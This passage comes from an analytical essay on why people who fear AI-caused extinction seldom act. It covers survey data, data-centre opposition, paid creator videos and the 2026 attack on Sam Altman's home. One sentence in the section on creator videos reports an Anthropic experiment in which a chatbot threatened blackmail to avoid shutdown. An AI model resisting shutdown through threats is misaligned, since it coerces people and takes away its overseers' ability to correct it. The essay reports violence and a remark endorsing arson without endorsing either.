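Low salience is the simplest explanation for why so many worried people do nothing. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, says a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 47% expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity, but only 32% expected it to be mostly bad for them personally. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls showed little sign of how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

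But low salience can't fully explain why so few people acted. The United States has roughly 174 million registered voters, so even the 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues would be about 3.5 million people, yet at most a couple of hundred attended the San Francisco protest in March.

People's beliefs about whether they can affect the outcome may explain some of that difference. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that the task is less about convincing people that superintelligence is bad than about "persuading people that they can make a difference". The voters who trusted neither party had a reason to doubt that they could make one.

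A third possibility is that nobody asked people to do anything. Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of the danger but no task for readers, and Amodei's three steps were for companies and governments. This explanation became easier to test on 23 September, when Sanders and Casar's bill gave people something to ask their representatives to support.

The fourth explanation is that surveys partly overstate the worry. Agreeing that AI will destroy humanity takes a second, commits the respondent to nothing and may express a general dislike of AI companies. The mismatched answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll support this, as does the drop from 53% to 27% when The Argument asked a different question of a different sample. But 27% of voters is still a lot of people, so this explains only part of the gap between concern and action.

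Finally, people may find AI too useful to oppose. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% of respondents had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users found it helpful. Marketplace reports that heavy users worry less, but it's unclear from the data whether using AI reduces worry or less worried people use it more. People who use chatbots can still sincerely fear AI, since cancelling one subscription would hardly change the risk.

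These explanations overlap, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| AI ranks too low | People who rank AI first act often, while equally frightened people who rank it tenth do not |
| Acting seems pointless | More people act after learning of a case in which public pressure changed a decision |
| Nobody made a clear request | Calls to Congress jump when campaigners supply a bill, a phone number and a script |
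| Survey answers cost nothing | Belief falls when people can answer "don't know" or have to give a probability |
| AI is too useful | Heavy users act less than light users who are equally worried |

Campaigners could test the second and third together. They could divide people who say extinction is likely into three equal groups and send one group a warning, another a warning with a bill and a phone number, and the last all of this plus an example of calls that worked. Then they would count the calls from each group. Reliably detecting a difference between call rates of 1% and 1.5% would take about 8,000 people per group, which is large for a survey but small for an email campaign.

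### Where people did act

Opposition to data centres shows that Americans will organise against AI under the right conditions. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten oppose building one near them, 48% strongly. A September 2026 Associated Press poll, described by Common Dreams, found that about 60% of voters in all parties support limits on new data centres and worry about local water and electricity prices.

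AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that in October 2025, 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, a larger share than for cryptocurrency, meat production or air travel.

Opponents of a data centre know which building they want to stop, which local officials will decide and when the meeting is. Their neighbours share the problem, and a few dozen people at a small meeting can change the result. This fits both the efficacy and clear-request explanations, but it doesn't prove either, because a data centre also directly threatens people's bills and surroundings.

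These campaigns may not be a result of warnings about AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct forms of opposition rather than expressions of the same feeling. The Argument's figures support that view, since voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. The two groups could still help each other in a vote on a particular site. But if a town refuses a data centre, it may just go to the next county, which does nothing about the danger of superintelligence.

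Laws aimed at preventing catastrophe have also passed without large crowds demanding them. In September 2025 California's governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In Britain, ControlAI won the signatures of more than 100 parliamentarians by talking to legislators directly about extinction. Nobody has reported comparing them with similar legislators whom ControlAI did not brief, so it is hard to say how many would have signed anyway. Still, unlike television viewers, legislators who hear the argument in a private meeting also get a specific request that they have the power to grant.

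### Paying creators to spread the warning

ControlAI has also tried to reach the public by paying online creators to make videos, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had together drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million.

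The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, including jobs as well as catastrophe. One fellow with a mostly female audience posted mainly about work.

The frames varied a good deal. Some videos showed how fast AI was improving or how existing systems had misbehaved, without mentioning extinction. ControlAI sponsored one called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which pairs a severe threat with an easy remedy. This pairing fits Witte's advice, though viewers might reasonably doubt that something so quick would be enough.

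The clearest example of framing comes from Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown, did badly at first. He then found a more lethal detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. The new title probably got more people to click, which matters because a warning can't persuade people who never see it. But clicks don't show that viewers changed their minds, and a title that exaggerates may make people trust the speaker less later.

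These figures measure reach and don't show whether viewers came to worry more, ranked AI higher among their concerns or contacted anyone. Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so even making the video does not necessarily convince its presenter. ControlAI could learn more by giving each video its own link to a tool for writing to legislators and counting the letters sent through each. It could also test whether a video changes opinions by showing it to a random half of a panel and surveying everyone a month later.

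### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. They reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written about extinction on Substack and posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

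Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". OpenAI gains if people see its critics as dangerous, but others with less at stake make a similar argument. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams finds the same thinking in Islamic State and among white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and also cites two examples involving AI. The suspect told podcast reporters before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, and the leader of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, came to see violence as a way to stop AI.

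The mechanism is plausible, but all these cases come from people who turned violent, so they don't show how many others held the same beliefs and stayed peaceful. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and almost none of those people attack anyone. Transformer makes the same point about climate change, where decades of talk about an existential threat have led to few attacks on oil executives.

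Neither comparison settles the question, because a warning could cause violence even if almost no one who believes it is violent. In Politico's poll, 17% of adults, or about 45 million people, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Suppose one person in 100 million would attack an AI executive in a given year without this belief, and the belief makes an attack ten times as likely. The expected number of attackers among the 45 million would rise from about 0.45 a year to 4.5, though only one in ten million of them would attack anyone. But if the belief had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them attacked someone that year, so a single case is compatible with either assumption.

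The suspect's beliefs may have caused the attack, or a man already inclined to violence may have looked for a cause to justify it. Hostility also has sources other than warnings about extinction. Within two days of the attack, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots at Altman's house. Many of the people who cheered online seemed angry at rich executives, much like those who celebrated the man accused of killing a health insurance chief executive in 2024.

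Abrams wants leaders to stick to facts and avoid "doomerism", but also to be open about the risks. That advice is hard to follow for someone like Hubinger, who believes the chance of everyone dying is above 10% and can't be open about the risk without sounding apocalyptic. The distinction between describing a danger and endorsing violence is clearer. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he had called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

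Transformer argues that political organising makes violence less likely by giving frightened people something useful to do. But the suspect had already found PauseAI, so contact with an organisation is evidently not always enough. An experiment could test this by warning people about extinction, with or without offering a lawful way to act, and then asking whether they would excuse an attack on a company. It would measure approval of violence, which is far more common than violence itself.
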